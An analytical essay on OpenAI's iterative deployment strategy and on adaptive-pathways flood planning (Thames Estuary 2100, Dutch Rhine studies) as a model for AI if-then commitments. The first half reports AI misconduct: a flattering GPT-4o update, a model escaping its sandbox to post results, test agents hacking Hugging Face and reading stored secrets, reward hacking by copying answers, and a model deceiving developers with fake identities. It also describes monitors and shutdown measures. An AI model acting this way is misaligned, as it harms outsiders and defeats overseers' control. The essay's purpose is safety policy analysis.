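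Use revealed what the tests had missed, but not in the careful way the theory describes. The small trial was misleading, probably because people tend to rate flattery well. The problem became obvious only when OpenAI released the update to all of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because its numbers looked good.

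OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a better example, a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI told it to post some results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public contest it had entered were to post them to GitHub, so the model got out of its sandbox and did that. In another case, each of its steps looked acceptable, but together they amounted to an attempt to get other systems' private solutions.

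None of OpenAI's existing tests had caught this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that checked the whole sequence of actions and could interrupt the model. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and saw no serious evasion in the several weeks between then and 20 July.

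This is good evidence for the method, although it comes from the company that was defending it. The group of users was small, and OpenAI was monitoring the model and could turn it off. OpenAI also learned something that more tests might never have caught, because nobody had known to test for that kind of persistence.

### Harm before release

While OpenAI was learning from its employees' use of one model, agents using other models took control of a machine underneath their sandbox during the company's hacking tests and began to move into its cloud systems. This happened the day before that July account appeared.

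Agents in these tests also broke into Hugging Face that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Two models took part, and one that OpenAI had kept for internal research did most of the damage while trying to complete its tests.

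There had been warnings around the end of May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission, and on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The staff on call on 27 June decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's training may also have made the behaviour worse, because it sometimes rewarded agents after they exploited a weakness in their environment, including one that copied the answer it was supposed to work out.

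After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release, and Google later confirmed similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they discounted signs that the systems around them were real.

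*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported more cases on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems. Four days later OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using another configuration error to get limited internet access. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments, according to the state's attorney general.

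None of these known incidents did nearly as much damage as NotPetya, and they led OpenAI to change its practices before anything worse happened. To that extent, the early harms were small enough to learn from. But they fell on outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test, and holding back the release could not protect them because the models could reach them without being released. OpenAI was also slow to notice. It acknowledged in August that its monitoring had concentrated on frontier training runs and employees' use, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

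### What a company can undo

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, but this could not undo any decision someone had already made on the flattering model's advice.

Information is also difficult to take back. When the long-running model posted its results to GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic. The results described a faster way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted stolen passwords or instructions for making a pathogen.

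Iterative deployment is hardest to do safely when the developer publishes a model's weights. Once people have copied them, the developer cannot monitor their use, repair a fault in every copy, cut off a criminal's access or stop anyone from training the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Better tools or further training may also make the model more capable, so the developer has to consider what it might be able to do in a year or two. The developer can still learn from users' experience and make the next model safer.

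A developer that wants to publish weights can still do most of its learning first. It might offer the model online for several months, invite outsiders to attack it, and publish only if they find nothing serious. It might also wait until comparable models have been in wide use for a while. Either way, publishing the weights needs much stronger evidence than any of the earlier steps.

There are good reasons to take that step for many models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that open models can help with cybersecurity and suit organisations that need to keep data on their own computers. Lehane also expected open models to increasingly approach today's frontier. If that is right, OpenAI can give other people time to prepare by withdrawing its own models, but this won't keep the capability out of circulation.

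### Whether correction keeps up

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The model used fake identities to deceive software developers and fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

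Outsiders published an important finding about one model when its successor was only weeks away. At that pace, a company may have to make decisions about a new model before it properly understands the last one.

Safeguards did improve quickly over the same months. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. By November, the work paused automatically if a research model reached the internet, and OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. These figures measure different things, but the change is encouraging.

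A company can also give itself more time by slowing down. OpenAI now accepts that its requirements for stronger evidence delay releases. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had already suggested that studying safety empirically could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. Companies therefore have some choice over whether correction keeps pace with capability, though slowing down will put a company with close rivals at a disadvantage.

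### Who acts on bad news

The best evidence that a developer will give up a release for safety reasons is OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model's October release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Gangwar adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, which is the kind of work in which those faults are dangerous.

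The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI plans to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults.

This decision was costly but probably good. It is weaker evidence for iterative deployment, since OpenAI found the problem in tests before release. The company may have based some of those tests on failures seen in earlier use, as it had with its long-running model, but any developer with good tests and the will to act on them could have done the same.

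The other cases are less reassuring. Some testers had doubts before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway. Before the Hugging Face breach, the monitoring tool worked, but the staff on call let the test continue. Time inconsistency makes a promise to withdraw a model hardest to keep when the model is about to make money, and a company that decides case by case has not even made that promise.

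Jackson concluded that OpenAI had made the right decision but that no private company should make it. He cited OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its models, and an incident in which its agents reached Australian government medical data and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Lehane, writing for OpenAI that month, also wanted mandatory national rules and conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". A regulator would have less to gain from a release, but it would still need its own access to the models and monitoring records so that it did not have to rely on the company to report bad news.

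### Exposure and catastrophe

OpenAI's other argument for releasing models gradually would apply even if tests were perfect. *Our principles* holds that society needs time to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and work out what to do, and that this cannot happen "in a vacuum". Schools can change their exams and banks can stop trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, but they are unlikely to do so for a technology that nobody has seen. If a company kept ten years of progress secret and then released it all at once, nobody would have had a chance to prepare.

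In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI speaks of a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This is an argument for giving some people early access, but not necessarily everyone. A developer can often warn the public by publishing its findings without releasing the model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, objects to the whole approach in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. Exposure to AI helps people adapt only if they survive it, and engineers can learn a great deal from failures, but not if the first serious one kills everyone. MIRI starts from the same uncertainty as OpenAI but reaches the opposite conclusion, that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, developers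 should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that.

Simple statistics show why small steps do not solve this problem. If a fault causes harm in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 1,000 people each use a model 30 times without harm, the company can be 95% confident that the fault appears in fewer than about 1 session in 10,000. That is useful for a minor fault, such as a rude answer. But if the public release leads to 100 million sessions a day, the fault could still appear 10,000 times a day. If a single case could start a pandemic, any trial large enough to reveal the danger would be too large to be safe. The actual risk is higher than this calculation suggests, because terrorists are unlikely to be among the first thousand vetted users.

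OpenAI's best answer is that dangerous systems will not arrive without warning. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, its failures should be only somewhat worse, and the company will meet a mild version of each danger first. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the 2025 statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports both sides. Its long-running model kept looking for a way out where earlier models had given up, which the company called novel behaviour. Capability may have grown smoothly, but behaviour changed enough to make the existing tests inadequate. However, the early failures were survivable, and OpenAI learned from them.

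MIRI's alternative works only if every capable developer waits, and researchers may struggle to learn how to control advanced systems without any to study. Still, failures of weak systems are limited evidence about strong ones. OpenAI has learned how to improve its sandboxes from agents that escaped and were then caught, but it can learn little from them about an agent capable of escaping unnoticed.

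OpenAI says in its principles that iterative deployment is not its only safety strategy. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would have less need of such limits if it were sure it could correct each system after release.

### When releasing in steps is safe enough

A company can reasonably learn by releasing a model when the people exposed could recover from the worst plausible failure at that step. A flattering chatbot usually meets this condition, although some users may be seriously harmed. A model that might coach someone in making a biological weapon does not. Agents that can hack are harder to judge by this condition. Employees may be able to use them under close supervision, but after the events of 2026 no developer should assume that a test environment will contain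 them.

The company needs to monitor the model wherever it runs, including in training and tests, and keep the weights for as long as it may need to correct the model. It also has to postpone each step until it has dealt with what it found in the last. This is hard to do with a fixed launch date. Someone not responsible for sales should have the authority to stop the release, and the people who receive alerts should know that they will not be penalized for a false alarm.

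Most of this has to be in place before anyone uses the model. During a test on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide whether an alert was serious enough to stop the test, and they decided wrongly. A company could instead commit in writing beforehand that any unauthorised internet access stops the work until someone has explained it. The company can make this if-then commitment without knowing which new capability will trigger it.

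## Adaptive pathways in climate planning: how the method works

Flood planners have to spend money on structures that may stand for a century without knowing how fast the sea will rise. If they build too low, people may drown, and if they build too high or too soon, they may waste billions. Since the 2000s, planners in the Netherlands and Britain have developed adaptive pathways, a method in which they settle some parts of a plan long in advance and leave others open until they have seen how fast the sea is rising.

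### Plans built around one forecast

Planners traditionally chose the most likely future, often by extending past trends, and designed the best plan for it. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, call this a static "optimal" plan and point out that it will probably fail if the future turns out differently. A planner can instead choose a single plan that gives acceptable results in most plausible futures. That is safer, but it may mean paying now for defences that are never needed, and it can still fail in a future the planner left out. When either kind of plan fails, people have to improvise, and by then there may be houses on the land needed for a new flood wall.

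Forecasts also go out of date quickly. When new national climate scenarios appeared in the Netherlands in 2006, officials had to revise the strategic plans based on the old ones. The government wanted a planning method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios.

The planners of London's tidal defences had a similar problem. Their central estimate was that extreme water levels in the Thames would rise by 90 cm by 2100. They first put the worst plausible rise at 4.2 m, then lowered it to 2.7 m after further modelling. A barrier designed for 4.2 m would have allowed for 1.5 m of water that they soon no longer considered plausible.

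### Asking when a measure fails

Most studies of climate change start with a scenario and work forwards, from temperature to sea level to flood damage. Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, started at "the opposite end of the effect chain". They asked how much change the existing Dutch water strategy could withstand before it no longer met its objectives. They called this point an adaptation tipping point, which is the same thing as a threshold in an AI safety framework. The term refers to the failure of a measure, which can happen without an abrupt change in the climate such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

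Suppose a dike meets the legal safety standard until the sea has risen by 50 cm. Engineers can calculate that limit without a forecast. They need a forecast only to estimate when the sea will reach it, which would take 100 years at 5 mm a year and 50 years at 10 mm a year. When scientists revise the forecast, the planners change the date but not the limit. Kwadijk and colleagues report that policy makers found it useful to hear uncertainty expressed as how long their present strategy would work.

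Reversing the question also shows what is likely to fail first. The study covered flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour. It found that climate change and sea level rise were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the Netherlands than to cause flooding there. Dutch planners might otherwise have concentrated on flooding.

This approach needs a clear objective, because planners need a standard to judge whether a dike has failed. Dutch law sets one for each area enclosed by dikes, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 1,250 a year that the water will reach a critical level. Without such a number, planners may only be able to say that one measure could cope with more change than another.

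### Two methods combined

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, the best-known version of adaptive pathways, combines two older methods.

In Adaptive Policymaking, planners write one basic plan and ask what could make it fail. They take some precautions immediately, to reduce harms they expect or hedge against less certain ones. They then choose signposts to monitor and prepare further actions in case a signpost reaches its trigger. But the method gives little guidance on finding the plan's weak points, ordering the actions, or deciding whether to take a precaution now or wait.

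Adaptation Pathways is better at putting actions in order. Planners test each measure, often on a computer, against many possible futures that unfold year by year, with wet and dry years as well as long-term trends. They note when the measure stops working in each future, which they call its "sell-by date", and work out what could replace it. The date only has to be roughly right. It may be enough to know that a measure will probably last 50 years, and will last at least 40 and at most 60. The method maps possible routes but does not explain how to turn them into a plan.

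Haasnoot and colleagues combined the map from Adaptation Pathways with the precautions, signposts and triggers from Adaptive Policymaking.

### From objectives to a map of routes

They illustrated the combined method with the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that supplies fresh water to much of the country in dry periods. They simplified the case a good deal, but it shows what planners do at each step.

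Planners begin by defining success. For the IJsselmeer, this meant no damage to nature, no floods, and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with shortages at most about once in ten years. They also list the main uncertainties. In the scenarios for the Netherlands, the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million.

The planners then compare these objectives with what would happen if nobody changed anything. The existing arrangements looked adequate for about 30 years, and modest improvements could add about ten more.

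Next, they collect options. They could keep more water in the lake in spring or let it fall further in a drought, and farmers could switch to crops that tolerate salt or dry soil. To prevent floods as the sea rises, they could build higher dikes around the lake and let it rise too, so that water still drains into the sea by gravity, or they could keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps.

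The planners estimate how long each option would work, discard the poor ones and join the rest into sequences. They can then see which choices rule out others. For example, if they choose the pumps and keep the lake at its present level, they can no longer raise it to store extra water. Planners call this a lock-in, and it is easy to overlook when one department chooses the pumps and another manages the water supply.

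The result looks like a metro map. Each line is a measure, and the distance along it represents time or the amount of sea level rise. A line ends where the measure stops working, and at transfer stations planners can switch to a different measure. In a simple example from the 2013 paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose among four actions:

- Actions A and D work for the whole century in every scenario.
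- Action B lasts only about another five years, after which the planners have to switch again.
- Action C lasts the century unless one particular scenario, X, comes true, in which case they have to switch to A, B or D.

These choices give nine routes. All of them meet the minimum standard, so planners choose among them by cost and side effects. Action C may be a sensible gamble if it is much cheaper than A or D. The switch away from C is a contingency branch, and planners know before they start which measures they could switch to and roughly what switching would cost.

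People with different priorities may prefer different routes, so Haasnoot and colleagues suggest keeping two to four that suit different points of view. A farmer and a conservationist may never agree on how high the lake should be in 2080, but their preferred routes may be the same for the next twenty years.

### What to do now and what to watch

The planners then decide what to do immediately. Some near-term actions deal with problems that already exist or will arrive soon. Others keep later routes open, such as reserving land for a future flood wall. Planners put off the remaining actions until conditions reach a trigger. This saves money and gives them time to learn, but keeping a route open can be expensive, since nobody can build homes on the reserved land.

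Planners monitor signposts to know when to act. A signpost might be the average rate of sea level rise over ten years at a particular place, with a trigger of 10 mm a year. When a signpost reaches its trigger, planners may adjust the plan, protect it against a new problem or take advantage of a new opportunity. If the analysis behind the plan no longer holds, they reassess the whole plan.

The most obvious signpost is often too rare to reveal a trend. A Dutch safety standard, for example, may concern a water level that occurs once in 1,250 years. Average sea level is much easier to track, but a short run of measurements may raise a false alarm after a few stormy years, and a longer one delays the warning. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, noted that people had worked on identifying signposts,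 but that how to design a system that detects change in time was still an open question.

Monitoring also has to last for decades, through changes of staff and government. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) describes a dilemma over how often to change the indicators. If planners keep changing them, nobody can follow a long-term trend, and the people who collect the data become cynical. But with fixed indicators, monitoring may become a routine that produces reports but no learning, and planners may miss unexpected harms.

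People may also work around a rule in ways the indicators don't show. Hermans and colleagues mention a water company that required central approval for replacing equipment above a certain cost. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to avoid the paperwork. This made the water system more reliable but raised costs, and a manager who looked only at requests for approval would not have known. Hermans and colleagues recommend that planners monitor the assumptions that are least certain and matter most to a plan's success, and involve the people who carry out the work.

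### How early the trigger must be

If the sea rises at a steady rate, planners can calculate when to start replacing a measure in the same way as for a car's fuel warning light:

**trigger level = threshold − (rate of change × lead time)**

A barrier might stop giving enough protection once the sea has risen by 0.60 m, and take 20 years to replace. If the sea rises by 8 mm a year, it will rise by 0.16 m during those 20 years, so the trigger for starting work has to be a rise of 0.44 m. If the sea rises by 15 mm a year, it will rise by 0.30 m in the same time, so the trigger has to be 0.30 m, even though the barrier's limit is still 0.60 m. Counting from zero, the sea would reach the trigger after 55 years in the slower case and 20 years in the faster one.

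Planners therefore need some idea of how fast the sea will rise, even though they don't need a forecast to find the threshold. Suppose they expect 8 mm a year and set the trigger at 0.44 m, but the sea then rises by 15 mm a year. It will reach the threshold in less than 11 years, and the city will spend more than nine years behind an inadequate barrier. By the time the new one is ready, the sea will have risen by a total of 0.74 m. If they instead set the trigger at 0.30 m and the sea rises by only 8 mm a year, the new barrier will be ready 17.5 years before anyone needs it. That wastes money, but most people would consider it the less serious mistake.

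Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) reached a similar conclusion about real coasts in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*. They found that planners can be confident of setting a trigger that comes before the threshold, but will struggle to avoid acting too early. Acting too early matters a great deal if the action is to move a community away from the coast, so they recommend that planners also monitor political, social, economic and cultural signals.

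The rate in the formula has to be the average over the coming lead time, which may differ from today's rate. If the rise speeds up steadily from 8 to 15 mm a year over the 20 years, the average is 11.5 mm a year and the trigger should be set at 0.37 m. In the Thames Estuary, sea level rise averaged about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. Planners who put 3.6 mm into the formula would set the trigger for the imaginary barrier at about 0.53 m. If the rate then jumped to 15 mm a year, they would have less than five years' warning for work that takes 20 years. The problem is worse for something that grows much faster than sea level, as AI capabilities may.

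Planners who check only every five years may notice up to five years late that the sea has reached the trigger, so they should allow a lead time of 25 years instead of 20. The trigger then falls to 0.40 m at the slower rate and 0.225 m at the faster one. More frequent checks are probably cheaper than starting a new barrier several years early.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan was one of the first large infrastructure plans to use these ideas. It covers the tidal Thames from Teddington, in west London, to the sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, led a six-year project that began in 2002 and cost about £16 million. It published the final plan in 2012.

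The most important structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river. It opened in 1984 and protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. It works with about 330 km of walls and embankments and several smaller barriers.

The planners worked out what the existing system could withstand and grouped the possible measures into four main packages, with some variants. In the package for improving the existing system, they would raise smaller defences when the water had risen by 20–30 cm. At 60–70 cm they would turn the Barrier's gates further than normal to hold back higher water, and restore high walls upstream. At 80–90 cm they would improve the Barrier itself and raise the defences downstream. This package could handle a rise of up to about 2.3 m. For the 4.2 m rise in their first worst case, they would need a barrage,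 a much larger structure across the estuary. The packages in between included land for storing floodwater and a new barrier further downstream.

The routes were the same until sea level rise exceeded 50 cm, and even after that the planners could switch between them at low cost. A cost-benefit analysis based on the central estimate slightly favoured a new barrier at Long Reach over improvements to the existing system. The ranking changed when the planners assumed a much higher rise, but in either case the near-term work was to maintain the existing defences and raise them where necessary. The best argument for the method is that the planners could be unsure about the 2070s and still know what to do in the 2010s. They were also lucky that earlier generations had left London with unusually strong defences, because a city that already floods every few years cannot wait decades to see how fast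 the sea rises.

According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, the original plan had four deadlines:

| Work | Original deadline |
|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 |
| Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise downstream defences again | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 |

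The planners expected to decide the future of the Barrier around 2050, which would leave about 20 years to build whatever they chose. By then they would also have roughly 40 more years of evidence about sea levels.

The threshold for the upstream walls is an average of 50 Barrier closures a year. The walls keep out ordinary high tides, so the Agency can leave the Barrier open. As the sea rises, more tides threaten to spill over the walls, and the Agency has to close the Barrier more often. It set the limit because frequent closures disrupt shipping, increase costs and leave less time for maintenance. It uses the average height of spring tides, the especially high tides that occur about every two weeks, to predict when it will reach the limit. The limit gives engineers a precise number to plan for, although the Barrier would not suddenly fail if closures exceeded it.

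The Agency monitors ten indicators. Sea level, extreme water levels and river flows feed into its model of flood risk. It also monitors the condition of the defences, the use of the Barrier, the number of people and properties at risk, erosion, wildlife habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. Some indicators are much easier to interpret than others. The 2021 review found clear evidence that sea level rise had accelerated. Recent data also showed higher river flows, but flows vary so much naturally that the Agency could not tell whether the increase would last. The number of people in the area had grown by 14% to 1.42 million, which makes a flood more damaging even if the river stays the same.

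Every five years the Environment Agency checks whether the estuary is changing as the plan assumed, and every ten years it reviews and updates the plan itself. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Agency's summary of the first five-year check, describes the check as an early assessment of whether anything needs to change before the full review. Depending on what it finds, the Agency can alter a deadline, revise its recommendations or switch to another route. It has already moved deadlines, for instance by bringing the decision on the Barrier forward from 2050 to 2040, as reported in its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

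### Fixed objectives and movable dates

The Thames planners fixed the level of protection they wanted, the options they would consider, the indicators they would monitor and the timetable for reviews. They left open which route they would take and exactly when they would take each step. When the Environment Agency reviewed the deadlines in 2021, it proposed changing the dates by which it had to raise the defences in each phase, but not the heights to which it would raise them.

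Parts of this plan resemble an if-then commitment. If the sea is rising faster than expected, the Agency has to raise the walls sooner, and it already knows how high to build them. The plan for the Barrier is looser. The Agency has to make a decision as the threshold approaches, but it has not committed to a new barrier over an improved one. An if-then commitment in an AI safety framework usually specifies more of the response, or at least the level of protection.

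The method also differs from adjusting as you go. A council that raises its flood walls after each flood is learning from experience, but it may find that it has already sold the land it needs or that the new wall will take 15 years to build. The Thames planners had looked for these problems in advance, and they had to review the evidence on a set date whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Even the fixed parts of the plan can change, because the Agency that wrote it also updates it. New technology may add an option, and a review may show that an indicator is useless. Changing the objective is more serious, because every threshold depends on it. If officials decided that London needed protection only against a flood with a 1 in 200 chance each year, the existing Barrier would appear adequate for much longer, and the trigger for replacing it would come years later. The deadline would disappear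 from the budget, and Londoners would be less safe even though the Barrier itself had not changed.

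## What the record of adaptive pathways shows and how far it applies to AI

Governments from New Zealand to Bangladesh have adopted adaptive pathways, and researchers have published hundreds of papers related to the method. There is good evidence that it helps people think through a long-term plan. There is much less evidence that they then carry the plan out, and hardly any that the method has prevented damage.

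### A decade of studies

For *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) screened 1,442 papers that cited at least one of the method's three founding papers. They added a few papers found in other ways and read 238 closely, of which 167 contained a case study. Residents, officials or other interested people took part in 68 of the case studies, though this does not mean that anyone adopted a plan as a result.

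Only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor. Thirteen set values that would trigger action, usually so that a computer model could generate possible pathways. Researchers have therefore worked much more on mapping pathways than on how to tell when to switch between them. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the method to AI, because an if-then commitment depends on its trigger.

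Haasnoot and colleagues found that planners had fully implemented few pathways worldwide, and they give three reasons. Most official planning documents are static, so plans meant to change do not fit into them easily. Decision makers dislike leaving developers unsure of future rules. And developers want to build and profit soon, while the politicians who approve their projects have short terms in office. These obstacles will not go away with time, although nobody could have completed a hundred-year plan in a decade even without them.

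The review's obvious weakness is that its authors helped to create the method. Haasnoot and Kwakkel wrote one of the three founding papers, and Lawrence helped to introduce the method in New Zealand. They judged whether it had improved decisions mostly from their own experience and planning documents. They report that it gave decision makers more confidence, drew attention to lock-ins and encouraged people to look further ahead. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, for example, officials and residents worried less once they saw that they did not have to pay for everything at once. These benefits are worthwhile, but people can also feel confident about a bad plan, so greater confidence does not show that decisions improved.

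Werners, Wise and colleagues (2021) were more cautious in *Adaptation pathways*, although Wise had led another of the founding papers. They identified 47 papers on practical applications, covering 19 distinct cases, all in land and water management. They found little evidence about which version of the method suited which situation, and researchers seemed to choose the version they already knew. Werners and colleagues called the method's usefulness "unproven, especially for practice".

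The most convincing test would compare flood damage in places that used the method with damage in similar places that did not. The 2024 review reports no such comparison, which would be difficult to make because severe floods are rare and the benefits of a good plan may take fifty years to appear. The best substitute is to look at what happened when particular groups tried to use the method.

### The Thames plan after ten years

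The Thames Estuary plan is probably the best example of planners changing a plan because of what their monitoring showed. In the plan's first full update, published in 2023, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising at about the rates in the original plan, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date for upgrading or replacing the Barrier. But the Agency was closing the Barrier more often, which suggested that it would need higher walls upstream sooner. Planners who checked only whether sea level matched the forecast might have left the date for those walls unchanged.

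The Agency now has better ways to predict closures too. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates many possible futures and gives the minimum, average and maximum numbers of closures. It accounts for sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles, river flow and improvements in forecasting.

The update also showed that the Environment Agency had badly underestimated how long planning would take. The Agency had allowed five years to plan the next upgrade of the defences downstream of the Barrier, and now allows 10 to 15. The deadline for that upgrade is still 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, before allowing any time for construction. The Agency also brought forward its decision on the Barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval.

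An error of this size would be much more dangerous in AI. The Thames planners underestimated one of their lead times by a factor of two or three, but they still had 17 years before the deadline. If an AI company expects to secure its model weights in one year and the work takes three, it may not find out until the dangerous model already exists.

The Environment Agency also kept all the options for the Barrier open, because their costs and benefits turned out to be closer than the planners had thought. It cut its estimate of intertidal habitat loss in the estuary from 1,200 hectares to 598. It has kept to its five-year schedule of checks so far, and added a summary of the 15-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* web page in August 2026.

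This is good evidence that an organisation can revise a plan for sensible reasons without abandoning its aims, but it does not yet show that the Agency will finish the walls on time. The work depends on landowners and other bodies, some of whom told the Agency they were unsure who was responsible for what.

### People who wanted a fixed answer

Residents of New Zealand's Hutt Valley turned down the chance to wait, even though waiting is how adaptive pathways are supposed to save money.

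The regional council wanted to protect the city of Lower Hutt for at least a century against a flood with a 1 in 440 chance of happening in any year. It offered residents two options. One was staged and cheaper in the short term, but the council would have to change it fairly soon. The other committed the council straight away to buying land and making more room for the river. Residents overwhelmingly preferred the second.

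Haasnoot and colleagues explain that the money was available then and might not have been later. The owners of the affected properties did not want to spend ten years wondering whether a future council would still buy them out. Their worry was reasonable because New Zealand councils review their long-term budgets every three years, and other projects compete for the same funds. Economists who calculate the value of waiting usually assume that somebody will act when the time comes. The residents doubted this, and in effect they paid extra to avoid time inconsistency.

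In Sweden, planners who tried a simplified version of the method thought more about what was vulnerable and had new ideas for dealing with sea level rise. But they used their better understanding of the uncertainty to justify a fixed solution. They believed the law limited what they could do, they had no experience with adaptive plans, and they did not want to prescribe future actions that might be difficult to enforce. The last reason is a good one, because if a town requires new houses to stand on higher ground, no official has to remember to act on a trigger thirty years later.

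US law allows agencies to write adaptive plans for managing water, but the 2024 review cites research showing that courts had rejected some because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties. If an agency says only that it will monitor a river and respond appropriately, it stays flexible, but nobody can tell whether it is obeying the law.

The Swedish planners feared being too specific about the future, while the American agencies lost in court because they were too vague. AI companies face both risks. If a company promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a regulator may have nothing to enforce.

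### Whether signposts give enough warning

Even a specific plan fails if the signal comes too late. Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation*, tested possible signposts for the Rhine. They simulated the river's flow from 2001 to 2100 under an unchanged climate, mild warming and strong warming, with 20 possible futures for each. They counted a signal when a signpost moved outside the range it had in the unchanged climate. Under strong warming, the signals came in these years:

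| Signpost | First of 20 futures | Half of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2003 | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days with flow below 1,200 cubic metres a second | 2003 | 2029 | 2050 |
| Low flow expected once in ten years | 2020 | 2078 | 2096 |
| Peak flow expected once in ten years | 2016 | 2050 | not by 2100 |
| Average flow, December to March | 2030 | not by 2100 | not by 2100 |

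Average summer flow was the best signpost, since floods and severe droughts vary too much by chance. But it still gave a probable false alarm in one future, only two years after the simulation began, when the climate had barely changed. Under mild warming, it gave a signal in fewer than half of the futures.

Haasnoot and colleagues also studied how people decide when to act. Students, water managers and policy makers took part in workshops and played a planning game in which they managed a river over decades. They meant to prepare for the future but mostly responded to floods that had already happened. In one session, policy analysts working on the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, went 50 years in the game without a serious flood. One of them concluded that nothing was happening and no measures were necessary. Two extreme river flows came soon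 afterwards, and the group took drastic action only then.

If professional planners behave like this in a game about planning, AI executives with a product to sell are unlikely to do better. This is a strong argument for choosing a trigger in advance, and for not using the first disaster as the trigger.

The Delta Programme has since worked on its own monitoring. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) reported that, under strong warming, average summer flow would give a signal around 2035–2045 by a conventional statistical test. This is at least a decade later than the typical date in the 2015 study, which used a different test, so the date of a warning can evidently depend a good deal on what evidence planners require.

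Haasnoot and colleagues suggest using weak signals to start research and preparations, and waiting for stronger ones before making large investments. They make an exception for measures that take a long time to build and protect against severe harm, because waiting for any signal may be too risky.

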